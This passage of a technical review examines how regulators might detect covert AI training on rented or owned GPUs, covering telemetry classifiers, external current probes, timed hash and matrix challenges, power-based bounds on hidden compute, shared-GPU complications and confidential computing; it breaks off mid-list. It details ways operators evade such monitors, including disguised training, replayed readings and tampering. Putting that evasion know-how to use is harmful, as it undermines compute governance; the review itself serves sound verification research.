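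Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, find that the optimizer update is the most recognizable phase of training. The GPU briefly draws noticeably less power during the update, which they expect is because memory speed limits it. But they measured power millions of times a second with their own probe. In some of their tests, a training cycle took only 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, so a monitor that takes one reading a second couldn't follow the phases within it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier presumably depends on slower or more irregular traces of the same activity.

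### Accuracy on new runs and new GPUs

The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a recent data-center GPU.

| Work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, language models with up to 70 billion weights |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training made to look like other work |
| Inference | 352 | Language models with up to 671 billion weights, speech recognition, image generation |
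| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle GPUs |

The classifier reached 98.2% accuracy on data from all nine models. It detected 98.90% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. The sample includes 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so most of the disguised runs must be in it, although the paper presents these figures as results for undisguised work.

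Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, leaving out each model in turn. It scored 100% on eight of the nine models and at least 99.4% on the B200. When trained on only one data-center GPU, it was more than 90% accurate on another, but when trained on only one desktop or laptop GPU, it often scored below 50% on data-center GPUs. A regulator would therefore need examples from a range of hardware, though not from every model it wanted to monitor.

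The classifier did better on unfamiliar GPUs than it did overall, probably because this test left out the disguised runs and the ninth GPU mostly ran programs already in the training data from the other eight. When Rahman and Tajdari held out each kind of undisguised work in turn, average accuracy was 97.6%. An unfamiliar program thus seems to lower accuracy more than an unfamiliar chip does.

The runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes each (about 65 hours in total), while a large training run lasts for weeks. A few of the features describe how memory use changes in the first 30 seconds, a substantial part of a three-minute run. A monitor started in the middle of a long run couldn't measure those changes.

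### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari tried to defeat their own classifier over five rounds. In each round they designed new disguises, measured how many escaped detection, and retrained the classifier on them. This produced 20 families of disguise. Before any retraining, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the disguise. After retraining, the classifier detected every disguise it had examples of.

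A more realistic test is to train the classifier on 19 families and try it on the one left out, since a real evader might invent a new method. Detection then averaged 92.2% but varied widely between families. (Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2% for this test, but that is the classifier's overall accuracy.)

| Disguises left out of the classifier's training data | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Four families that used several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
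| Fourteen single-GPU families designed without knowledge of the classifier | 93.8% on average, 59% at worst |
| Two families designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43% and 87% |

The first row is the most encouraging for a regulator, because nobody can train a very large model on one GPU. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that GPUs training together are easier to recognize because they exchange so much data over NVLink. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could detect only its indirect effects, such as changes in power or utilization. The tests also used no more than eight GPUs, all in one server.

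The last row covers the most dangerous case. Rahman and Tajdari compare it to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier and designing a training run around its weaknesses. The best disguise of this kind evaded the classifier more than half the time. The scenario is plausible for their own classifier because they have released it. A regulator that adopted the method would be safer training its own version and keeping the details private.

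All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard AI framework. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test disguises that use custom GPU kernels, which give developers finer control over the hardware. They argue that the most effective ways of hiding training would be uneconomic for the largest models. That is plausible, but they give no figures for how much each disguise slowed training.

### How many alarms would be correct

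A 3.06% false-positive rate sounds low, but hidden training is probably rare, and then most alarms would be false. If *p* is the share of cases that are hidden training, *r* the share of these that the classifier detects, and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 cases in which the customer has declared that no training is taking place.

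| Share that is hidden training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 54%, as the paper's test results imply | about 53,400 | about 1,410 | 97% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.39% of alarms were correct (the classifier's precision), but only because more than half of the test data was training. If one case in 1,000 were training, about 31 of every 32 alarms would flag an innocent customer. If the guilty customers also all used the disguise that the classifier detects 43% of the time, only 1.4% of alarms would be correct.

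If one case in 1,000 is training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. Raising the alarm threshold would lower the rate, but the classifier would then miss more training. The paper doesn't report how much more.

### Windows, runs and repeated alarms

The "cases" in the table appear to be windows within runs rather than whole runs, although the paper refers to predictions on held-out runs. The headline accuracy is based on 26,496 windows, about 19 per run, each overlapping the next by half. The recall and false-positive rate also appear to describe windows, because together with the reported precision they imply that 54% of the test cases were training, whereas 62% of the runs were.

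A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows. At a 3.06% false-positive rate, a GPU running no hidden training would trigger about 88 false alarms a day on average. A monitor could not act on a single alarm at that rate, so it would have to wait for several from the same GPU.

If three alarms in a row are required and the errors are independent, the chance of a false detection is 0.0306³, or about 3 in 100,000, while the chance of detecting hidden training is 0.989³, or about 97%. If one case in 1,000 involves hidden training, about 97% of the triple alarms would be correct, compared with 3% of single alarms.

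But the errors are probably not independent. A chatbot that looks like training in one window may well look like training in the next, because it is the same program on the same GPU. If all false alarms came from workloads that always trigger the classifier, waiting for more alarms would not filter any of them out. Even if just a tenth of the false alarms came from such workloads and the rest were random, only about 24% of the triple alarms would be correct, and waiting for a fourth or fifth would hardly help.

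The paper offers weak evidence that many errors persist. Accuracy was between 98.2% and 99.0% for every window length from 15 seconds to two minutes. If random noise caused most of the errors, eight times as much data should have removed far more of them. This isn't proof, since combining several short windows differs from analyzing one long one. A breakdown of false alarms by workload would show whether errors persist, but Rahman and Tajdari don't provide one.

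They also tested fewer than 60 distinct workloads that weren't training, too few to find out whether one ordinary workload in 1,000 always looks like training. They acknowledge that the sample lacks inference services with many simultaneous users, data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics. These are common in real data centers, so the false-positive rate could be quite different there.

An alarm could still justify further investigation. An operator could check the customer's records or ask for an explanation. Suspending a customer on this evidence alone would be much harder to justify.

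### Whether the method carries over to shared GPUs

Rahman and Tajdari describe no tests with MIG, vGPU or several tenants on one GPU, so their 98.2% result doesn't contradict the narrower claim that sharing makes repurposing hard to detect. Whether the classifier would work on a shared GPU depends first on which of the nine readings an operator can still get for each tenant.

| Reading | One tenant's vGPU | One MIG instance |
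|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Available | Missing from NVML, but DCGM has related counters |
| Memory utilization | Available | Missing from NVML, but DCGM has related counters |
| Memory in use | Available | Available |
| Power and temperature | Merged with other tenants | Merged with other tenants |
| Both clock speeds | Merged with other tenants | Merged with other tenants |
| PCIe traffic in both directions | Merged with other tenants | Merged with other tenants |

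The vGPU column is based on NVIDIA's sample output, which lists power, clocks and PCIe traffic for the physical GPU but not for each vGPU. For MIG, a user of Ray, a program that distributes work over many machines, found that NVML's memory request works on an instance but its utilization request doesn't (Ray forum thread, *Dashboard fails to show utilization for nodes with MIG slice*).

vGPU thus merges six of the nine readings, and NVML provides only one for each MIG instance. The first two feature groups contain 132 of the classifier's 166 features. An operator could calculate 49 of these for each vGPU tenant and at most 18 for each MIG instance. The lost features include all those based on power, which Rahman and Tajdari consider the hardest trace for an evader to remove.

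Merging also changes what the remaining features mean. If one tenant trains a small model while another runs a chatbot on the same GPU, the power reading combines both workloads, and the classifier has had no examples of such combinations. If it raised an alarm, the operator would know at most that somebody on the GPU might be training. If it raised no alarm, the chatbot might have accidentally obscured the training.

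Even the readings for individual tenants can be wrong. In *Nvidia-smi GPU metrics shows "combined" results when there are multiple vGPUs*, a user reports that NVIDIA's tool showed 95% load for one virtual machine and 0% for another, when each was running a constant load of about 50%. This is one person's unexplained report, but such an error would lead a monitor to suspect the wrong customer.

The obvious remedy under MIG is to train a new classifier on DCGM's counters, which include tensor-core activity for each instance. These counters might work better than the readings they replace, because tensor-core activity more directly reflects the arithmetic AI uses, but they would need checking first. In *MIG Instances Utilization Calculation*, a user with an H100 divided into four instances found each instance 98% to 99% active, while the same counter for the whole GPU showed 42%. A classifier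 trained on one kind of figure could easily misclassify workloads if given the other.

These problems don't arise when a customer rents a whole GPU, the kind of hardware on which the classifier works best, but the customer may be able to tamper with the monitor. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system or hypervisor. This describes a tenant in a container, where the provider runs the driver. Under passthrough, the monitor would have to run in the tenant's own virtual machine, where the tenant could stop it or change its output.

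### Finer counters and the search for secret miners

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) relies on much more detailed readings from Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool that records performance counters for each kernel. Rahman and Tajdari put the tool's overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. That is too slow for continuous monitoring. If an operator measured only a thousandth of the work, the average slowdown would fall to between 1.2% and 5.3%, but a customer might notice when measurements were being taken.

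According to its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave* uses the extra detail to check claims about the size of a model used for inference. The software searches for a model that would break the claimed limit and still fit the counter readings. For example, if a provider says that its model has at least a certain size, the claim fails if a smaller model would fit the readings equally well. Rahman and Tajdari credit the method with 87% to 93% accuracy on inference workloads. That figure can't be compared with their 98.2%, because *Wave* doesn't try to detect training.

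Fine-grained counters can slow programs less if the hardware supports the monitoring. *ShadowScope* (2025), by Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, compares running kernels with recordings of their normal behavior to detect tampering. A version with a checking mechanism built into the chip slowed programs by only 4.6%. But it requires a modified chip and a record of how trusted kernels behave, which a monitor is unlikely to have for a customer's secret training program.

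Detecting secret cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for detecting secret training. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), by Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, applied random forests and another classifier to hardware performance counters. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it predicted that miners might evade detection by limiting their activity, but would then earn less. A developer hiding a training run faces a similar trade-off between concealment and speed.

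*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) used readings from nvidia-smi to look for programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency on someone else's GPU. It compared three configurations of a mining program with two graphics programs and a video game, all on one desktop GTX 3060. The researchers tested ordinary mining software instead of live malware because virtualization, which would have contained the malware, made the GPU too slow. Their results therefore don't show whether the method works on a virtualized GPU.

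Secret mining also differs from secret training in who controls the readings. The owner of a hijacked computer wants to find the miner and has no reason to falsify the readings. A company that secretly trains a model in its own data center controls both the training and the software that reports it.

### If the operator falsifies the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's results all depend on unaltered readings. When the suspect owns the hardware, Rahman and Tajdari assume that the GPU has protections that keep its owner from disabling the monitoring, changing the values or sending false ones to the verifier. Monfared and colleagues assume the opposite, so the two papers are about different situations.

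An operator can forge convincing readings without understanding the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that they can record the readings from a permitted job and replay them while the GPU does something else. The classifier would then correctly identify the recorded job as inference. Adding more disguises to its training data wouldn't help, because the replayed readings would contain no trace of the hidden run.

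## Measuring a GPU without trusting its own readings

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software in two ways. It can send the GPU a calculation, check the result and time the response on its own clock, or it can put its own sensor on the GPU's power cables, below the hypervisor and all other software. Researchers tried both in 2026, almost always on GPUs running only one customer's work.

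### Four timed challenges

Monfared and colleagues call the verifier's computer the challenger. In each round, the challenger sends the GPU a task containing a new random number, called a salt, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. It checks that the answer is correct and records how long it took. If other work is using the part of the GPU that the task needs, the answer comes late. There are four kinds of task, each for a different part of the GPU.

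**Hash puzzle.** A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random. The GPU has to find an input x for which

H(salt, x) < target

The only known way to solve the puzzle is to keep trying inputs. If each try succeeds with probability p, the GPU needs 1/p tries on average, while the challenger needs one hash to check the answer. Monfared and colleagues used a hash function that uses a lot of memory (a megabyte per thread in their tests), so the puzzle occupies memory as well as compute units.

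**Sequential delay function.** The GPU starts with a number g and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors can't speed up a chain of squarings. A chain takes nearly the same time on every run, whereas the time for a hash puzzle depends on luck. To load the whole GPU, the researchers ran up to 256 chains at once on its ordinary arithmetic circuits. The GPU returns a short proof that lets the challenger check y without repeating the squarings.

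**Matrix product.** The GPU derives two n × n matrices, A and B, from the salt, multiplies them on its tensor cores and hashes the product C. If the hash is above a limit, the GPU starts again with new matrices. At difficulty d this takes 2^d products on average, or about 2^d × 2n³ operations. The challenger checks the final product by choosing a random vector r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product passes one check at most half the time, and k checks at most 2^−k of the time.

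The researchers use n = 32,768, so one matrix product takes 7 × 10^13 operations. Their five checks take about 3 × 10^10, some 2,000 times fewer, and a wrong product passes all five at most 3% of the time. The challenger also needs the full product, which has over a billion entries, and must allow for the small rounding errors GPUs normally make.

**Memory test.** The challenger first has the GPU store a large block of random data in its own memory. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, it sends a task that reads this data in random order. If another program has pushed the data out to the host's memory, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link, which adds a delay of roughly

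ΔT ≈ S / B

where S is the number of bytes it fetches and B is the speed of the link. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, the response took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in host memory than when it was in the GPU's own memory. The researchers produced the slow case by placing the block in host memory themselves. They also ran a language model with 72 billion weights beside the test. The model was too big for the GPU, part of the block spilled into host memory, and the responses slowed visibly.

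| Challenge | What it mainly occupies | Cost to the GPU's user |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Memory and compute units | Continuous load, more power and memory, slower language models |
| Delay function | Ordinary arithmetic circuits | Continuous load, more power and memory, slower language models |
| Matrix product | Tensor cores | Continuous load, high power, extra memory |
| Memory test | Memory capacity | Little power or speed, but 60 gigabytes of memory in the H100 test |

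The memory test has low overhead only in a narrow sense, because it leaves the customer just 20 of the 80 gigabytes on a standard H100. A customer can also easily pass it while running a small hidden job, since training that fits in those 20 gigabytes displaces nothing, even if it keeps every compute unit busy.

Monfared and colleagues didn't measure how often a verifier would accuse an innocent operator (a false positive) or miss a guilty one (a false negative) with any of the four challenges, even where a gap of 350 milliseconds looks easy to detect. They also left the choice of time limits to future work.

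### How many puzzles a verifier needs

Theory gives error rates for the hash puzzle, at least. If the GPU tries R inputs a second, it finds solutions at an average rate of λ = Rp. Solve times follow an exponential distribution, so a slow GPU sometimes solves a puzzle in less time than a fast one. The challenger therefore sets n puzzles one after another and adds up the times.

Suppose it requires at least λmin solutions a second. The GPU passes if the total time S satisfies

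S ≤ χ²(2n, 1 − α) / (2λmin) + n·t₀

Here α is the chance of wrongly failing a GPU that works exactly at the required rate, t₀ is the network delay per puzzle, and χ² is a value from a standard statistical table. For 20 puzzles and a 5% false-rejection rate, χ² is 55.8, so the total time, excluding network delay, must stay below about 27.9/λmin.

If the required rate is one solution a second, a GPU that just meets it takes 20 seconds on average to find 20 solutions, and passes if it finishes within 27.9 seconds. A GPU at half the required rate takes 40 seconds on average and fails about 93% of the time. Smaller shortfalls are much harder to detect.

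| Speed compared with the required rate | Chance of failing with 20 puzzles | Chance of failing with 100 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 28% | 73% |
| 50% | 93% | Over 99.9% |

These figures come from the formula, and a real GPU might also slow down when hot. Even in theory, a 5% rate is awkward for continuous monitoring, because a GPU that just meets the requirement and takes the test once a minute would fail 72 times a day on average. The paper also gives a simpler rule, which fails the GPU if its average solve time exceeds 1/λmin. With 20 puzzles, that rule would fail the same GPU about 47% of the time.

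### What a late answer shows

A late answer shows that something competed with the challenge. Monfared and colleagues ran hash puzzles on a T4, a small data-center GPU, next to two language models. A model using about 2 gigabytes of memory delayed the answers moderately, and one using about 9 gigabytes delayed them longer. But the challenger measures only the total delay. Three tenants with small models might delay a puzzle as much as one tenant with a large model, and the challenger couldn't tell the two cases apart.

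The competing programs in these tests were all running inference. The results therefore don't show that training delays a puzzle in any recognizable way.

On a shared GPU, the puzzle would presumably run in one tenant's virtual machine or MIG instance, and how much it reveals about the other tenants depends on how the operator shares the GPU. Busy tenants delay the puzzle under vGPU's best-effort scheduling but should hardly affect it under fixed-share scheduling or in a separate MIG instance. The memory test is similarly limited because vGPU and MIG both reserve memory for each tenant, so other tenants can't push the test data out.

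The challenges would therefore reveal less when the provider separates tenants more thoroughly. To test the whole chip, the challenger would have to give every tenant a challenge at the same time or ask the operator to clear the GPU first. Monfared and colleagues do not describe any experiments with MIG or several virtual machines on one GPU.

A delay can also come from another GPU through shared host memory, the effect that Song and colleagues measured.

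Even if an answer arrives on time, a different GPU may have computed it. Monfared and colleagues propose checking for tiny rounding differences between GPU models. A verifier can use these to tell that an H100 did the work, but not which H100, and the researchers accept that an operator could use another GPU of the same model. This is a serious gap if the verifier wants to know whether a particular GPU is training, since an idle GPU next to it could solve the puzzle. The verifier could close the gap by challenging all the declared GPUs at once, unless the operator also has undeclared ones.

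Running the puzzle on every GPU at full load would stop all customers' work. If the puzzle takes only 30% of each GPU, the remaining 70% is available for other work, declared or not. A regulator could use the full-load version occasionally, but the operator could pause a hidden training run during the test.

### Reading the current from outside

A sensor on the power cables doesn't use any of the GPU's time. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cables feeding one H200, a successor to the H100. The probe senses the current's magnetic field, so it needs no software on the host. It took about 10 million readings a second in five-second recordings.

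They made 930 recordings of undisguised work: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI programs such as sorting and copying data. The AI recordings covered 17 models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Their classifier used two random forests in sequence, as Rahman and Tajdari's did. Most of its 30 features describe how the signal is spread across frequencies.

The classifier was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data, whereas answering "training" every time would have been right 55% of the time. Its average F1 score over the three kinds of work was 0.955. It was still about 95% accurate when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so a much slower and presumably cheaper instrument might be good enough.

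They then disguised training in four ways and made 680 more recordings. They fitted a classifier to three of the disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, and the hardest one between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a check for the optimizer update raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%, but caused some new false alarms on recordings they hadn't used to set the check. For the four models with published speeds, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

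These results are good, but the test was narrow. All the recordings came from one GPU, and each contained a single workload. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, but a chatbot spends much of its time generating answers one token at a time, which loads the GPU differently.

### Checking work against a declaration

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier needs examples of training, and it works better with examples of the disguises an operator might use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a check that needs recordings only of permitted work. The operator declares what the GPU will run, and the verifier records the current while the GPU runs it. Software then flags any later stretch of current that doesn't resemble those recordings.

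Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 in 62 runs. The declared work was processing prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle, all with one small model of 168 million weights. The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and scores each five-second window as more unusual the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a second set of recordings of declared work would exceed it. An alarm requires three out of five consecutive windows to exceed the threshold, with a new window starting every second.

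The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, which weakens the evidence for a low false-alarm rate. The monitor raised no alarm during the 28 minutes of declared inference it watched, but a test that short can't rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day.

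The check depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time, which a verifier would notice immediately. But when idle time was missing only from the recordings the software learned from, and not from those that set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms that would have revealed the mistake. An operator who secretly trains a model during the recording session can also reduce detection to 0% without causing any alarms.

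A silent monitor is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Kimpson suggests testing it on some training that the verifier knows about. This would expose the idle-time mistake, since the monitor with that mistake flagged only 0.17% of such training, compared with 100% for the working one. The test can still miss other faults. One corrupted monitor flagged over 99% of openly run training but missed a hidden run that looked more like inference. The verifier also has to supervise the recording session and repeat it on several days. In a rough test with recordings from a single day, the software flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

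An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and its scores didn't distinguish those programs from training. Such an alarm is reasonable under an agreement that limits a GPU to a short list of jobs, but it is poorly suited to an ordinary cloud, where customers don't announce their programs in advance.

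### How much computation power readings can rule out

Recognizing training is easier than measuring how much computation a GPU did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could go unnoticed if the verifier knew the total energy exactly. They divide the energy into three parts:

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

C₁ is the number of declared operations and C₂ the number of hidden ones. The two values of r are the average energy per operation of each kind, and E₀ is the energy the GPU would use if it computed nothing. The verifier knows E and, from the operator's declaration, C₁. It doesn't know the other four quantities.

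On an A100, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and by a factor of nearly 2 with the values being multiplied. Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

Suppose an operator declares 16-bit work that uses 42% of an A100's peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second. Uncertainty in the energy used per operation amounts to 143 watts, and uncertainty in the power the GPU uses without computing adds another 41 watts. The operator could therefore use up to 184 watts for hidden work and still report a plausible total. The lowest measured energy per operation was 0.51 picojoules, so 184 watts could power 3.6 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.16 times the GPU's peak rate for 16-bit work. The hidden work could exceed that peak by using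 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast.

This worst case assumes that everything favors the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice. To test how much of it could be achieved, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs with almost the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the GPU's capacity without exceeding the limit for an honest run, so the true worst case for this kind of meter is between 0.41 and 1.16.

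More information shrinks the range considerably. In this table, each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of the GPU's capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, the declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
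| The GPU had a program loaded throughout | 0.059 |

The last figure is encouraging because, over a 30-day month, it would limit hidden work on one A100 to about 5 × 10^19 operations, compared with at least 3 × 10^20 in the runs that the researchers built. But it requires the verifier to confirm the clock speed independently, which no verifier can yet do, and to know by some other means that the declared work really ran. Without an independently confirmed clock speed, re-running the declared work leaves the bound near 1.

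Kimpson and colleagues measured energy with the A100's own counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument. An outside meter would also include power supply losses and the energy used for cooling, which would increase the uncertainty. They don't extend the calculation to many GPUs.

The figure of 1.16 is compatible with the high detection rates in the two studies of supply current, because those studies used the pattern of the current over time, in which training has a recognizable rhythm. A total over the whole period does not show that rhythm.

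### One sensor, several tenants

All the current for a GPU board flows through the same few conductors, so a probe around them measures the total drawn by every tenant's work plus the board's idle draw. Software can hide a tenant from the operating system or give it a separate instance, but the tenant's current still flows through the shared conductors. The verifier therefore has the same problem as an operator trying to divide a power reading among tenants.

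On some hosts a tenant can get the combined figure too. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a program in a container with one small MIG instance could read the power draw of the entire A100 through NVML. However, the study had only one victim at a time and did not cover separating one tenant's power draw from another's.

*On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) estimated each MIG instance's share of GPU power in software. No single power model worked well across different workloads, but models fitted to particular programs were more accurate. However, those models rely on activity readings from each instance, which a verifier who doesn't trust the operator can't use. We know of no published study that separates tenants with an external sensor.

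The closest evidence comes from Kimpson's tests in which training and inference ran as two programs on one GPU. The check flagged every window of all three mixtures, but it treated each mixture as one undeclared signal and didn't identify which program was training.

Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their recordings and tried it on the same mixtures. The version without disguised examples detected all the training in two mixtures and none in the third. The version with disguised examples detected all the training in all three, but labeled every window of ordinary prompt processing as training. The rebuilt classifier was only 91% accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, compared with 97% for the original, so this isn't an exact test of their method. Still, the results suggest that a classifier's accuracy on single workloads doesn't reliably predict its accuracy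 on shared GPUs.

Checking declarations could also become impractical with several tenants. If workloads look different when they run together than when they run separately, the verifier needs recordings of the combinations. Four tenants who can each run any of ten declared workloads produce 715 possible combinations, without counting differences in how busy each tenant is.

Time slicing might make it possible to separate tenants' signals, because only one tenant computes at a time. Kimpson's equipment would take roughly 420 readings during a vGPU turn of about 2.1 milliseconds. A verifier might be able to find the boundaries between turns and then analyze every fourth turn as a separate signal, but would still need the operator's schedule to know which tenant had each turn. Kimpson's mixtures would be a good first test, since the driver switched between the two programs and the recordings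 are public. The method wouldn't work between MIG instances, which all compute at once.

Power measurements taken farther from the GPU mix together more customers' work. A meter on a building's supply is easier to install than a probe on every board, but it measures the combined draw of all the customers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and that total isn't enough to identify it as an AI site.

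The regular rise and fall in total power may be more useful. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data center in which training makes the power rise and fall about once a second. Its method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. Two readings a second were enough. The best disguise tested avoided detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of the disguised runs triggered an alarm over a full day. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

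None of this power data came from a real data center, and the simulation favors detection because the large run accounts for 90% of the peak AI power. Four smaller training runs, each with just over 1%, stay in the background whether or not the large run is present, and the method isn't meant to find them. A customer with a small share of a building would be part of that background. Other work with a similar rhythm could also cause an alarm.

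A verifier could partly connect a tenant to a GPU by combining timed puzzles with current measurements. It could send puzzles to the tenant's virtual machine and measure the current drawn by the GPU that supposedly hosts it. If the current changes in step with several puzzles, the tenant is probably on that GPU. If correct answers arrive on time but the current doesn't change, another GPU probably did the work. Nobody has tested this combination, and it would show only where a cooperating tenant's work runs. The verifier still wouldn't know which other tenants' work accounted for the rest of the current.

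## How protecting tenants from each other changes what an observer can see

Most protections against leakage between tenants mainly limit what neighboring tenants can see, which would be of little help in attributing compute use anyway. They have little or no effect on what the operator can see. Confidential computing, however, treats the operator as a possible attacker, so it removes many of the readings an operator would use to classify a customer's work.

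### Separating tenants

The simplest protection is a dedicated host, a server that the provider reserves for one customer. It stops timing leaks between tenants, both within one GPU and between GPUs in the same server, but the provider must still clear the memory before the next customer arrives. If a customer needs only one GPU in an eight-GPU server, the other seven sit idle and someone still has to pay for them. A dedicated host makes attribution easier, because the server's power draw, network traffic and GPU time all belong to one account.

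If tenants share a GPU, the hardware can divide its caches and TLBs between them. MIG already divides the L2 cache. Jin and colleagues recommend two TLB designs from earlier research, both of which require new chips. One gives each tenant a fixed part of the TLB. The other fills the TLB partly at random, so that its entries no longer reveal which addresses a program used.

On existing GPUs, NVIDIA's vGPU software could clear the TLBs after every turn, but each tenant would then have to look up its translations again when its next turn began. Jin and colleagues doubt that this would be practical, though they didn't measure the slowdown. It would depend on how long turns last. If the extra lookups took 0.1 milliseconds, a tenant would lose about 5% of a 2.1-millisecond turn but only 0.3% of a 30-millisecond one.

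Dividing or clearing these buffers affects an auditor who rents a share of the GPU to time the neighbors, but not the operator's counters. Jin and colleagues also suggest that tenants watch for unusually frequent TLB misses, which can indicate an attack, and respond by pausing their work or moving to another machine. An honest auditor's measurements would cause the same misses, so the tenants it wanted to observe might pause or move.

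### Noise, coarser clocks and restricted counters

Tenants can also hide their activity by adding noise. On a vGPU, a tenant can run a thread that reads memory at random addresses. Under MIG, Gu and colleagues suggest renting a second instance and issuing memory barriers from it at random. They didn't test this, but one extra workload that launched 3,000 kernels a second cut their covert channel's capacity from 1,570 to 970 bits per second.

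A tenant could put the barriers in its main program instead, but they would slow that program's memory accesses considerably. It could also merge its work into fewer, longer kernels, which would leave a neighbor fewer launches to time. Gu and colleagues expect merging kernels to take a lot of engineering, especially for programs built on closed libraries that use many short kernels.

Adding noise is the one tenant-side defense that clearly makes it harder for the operator to attribute compute use. The operator's counters include the extra work, so they overstate how much useful computation the tenant did. A tenant who adds random activity for privacy also does much the same thing as a developer who disguises a training run, and the operator can't tell the motive from the readings.

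An observer can limit the protection a coarser clock gives by timing many reads together. Gu and colleagues measured a delay that adds about 11 clock cycles to a read of roughly 1,570. A clock that advanced once every 1,000 cycles would usually not register this delay in a single read. But if the neighbor kept launching kernels, the delays over 1,000 consecutive reads would total 11,000 cycles, which the clock would register. Those reads would take about a millisecond, and the classifier that identified language models used only one value per millisecond.

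NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode restricts CUDA's timer for GPU events, a clock that programs normally use, and NVIDIA (2025) warns developers that it becomes inaccurate. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that the timer can even return negative durations, and they describe the restriction as a deliberate defense against timing attacks. They used a different clock on the GPU instead. A verifier that sends timed puzzles has its own clock and wouldn't notice the change.

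Restricting performance counters stops tenants from reading fine-grained activity directly. According to NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*, only administrators can read them by default, but an administrator can open them to everyone if developers need them. The restriction is somewhat inconvenient for developers, while the operator loses nothing. It gives limited protection against timing attacks, which don't need these counters.

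### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing lets a customer use a rented machine without trusting whoever runs it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs how NVIDIA's version works on an H100. NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret, so the paper relies on the company's open-source drivers, its patents, and observation of the traffic between driver and GPU. The process has six steps:

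1. The host's processor creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets. This requires a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV technology.
2. The GPU starts up. Its security processors check that NVIDIA signed each piece of firmware before they run it.
3. The driver inside the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 separate keys from it, 32 of them for the copy engines that move data in and out.
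4. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of its control registers.
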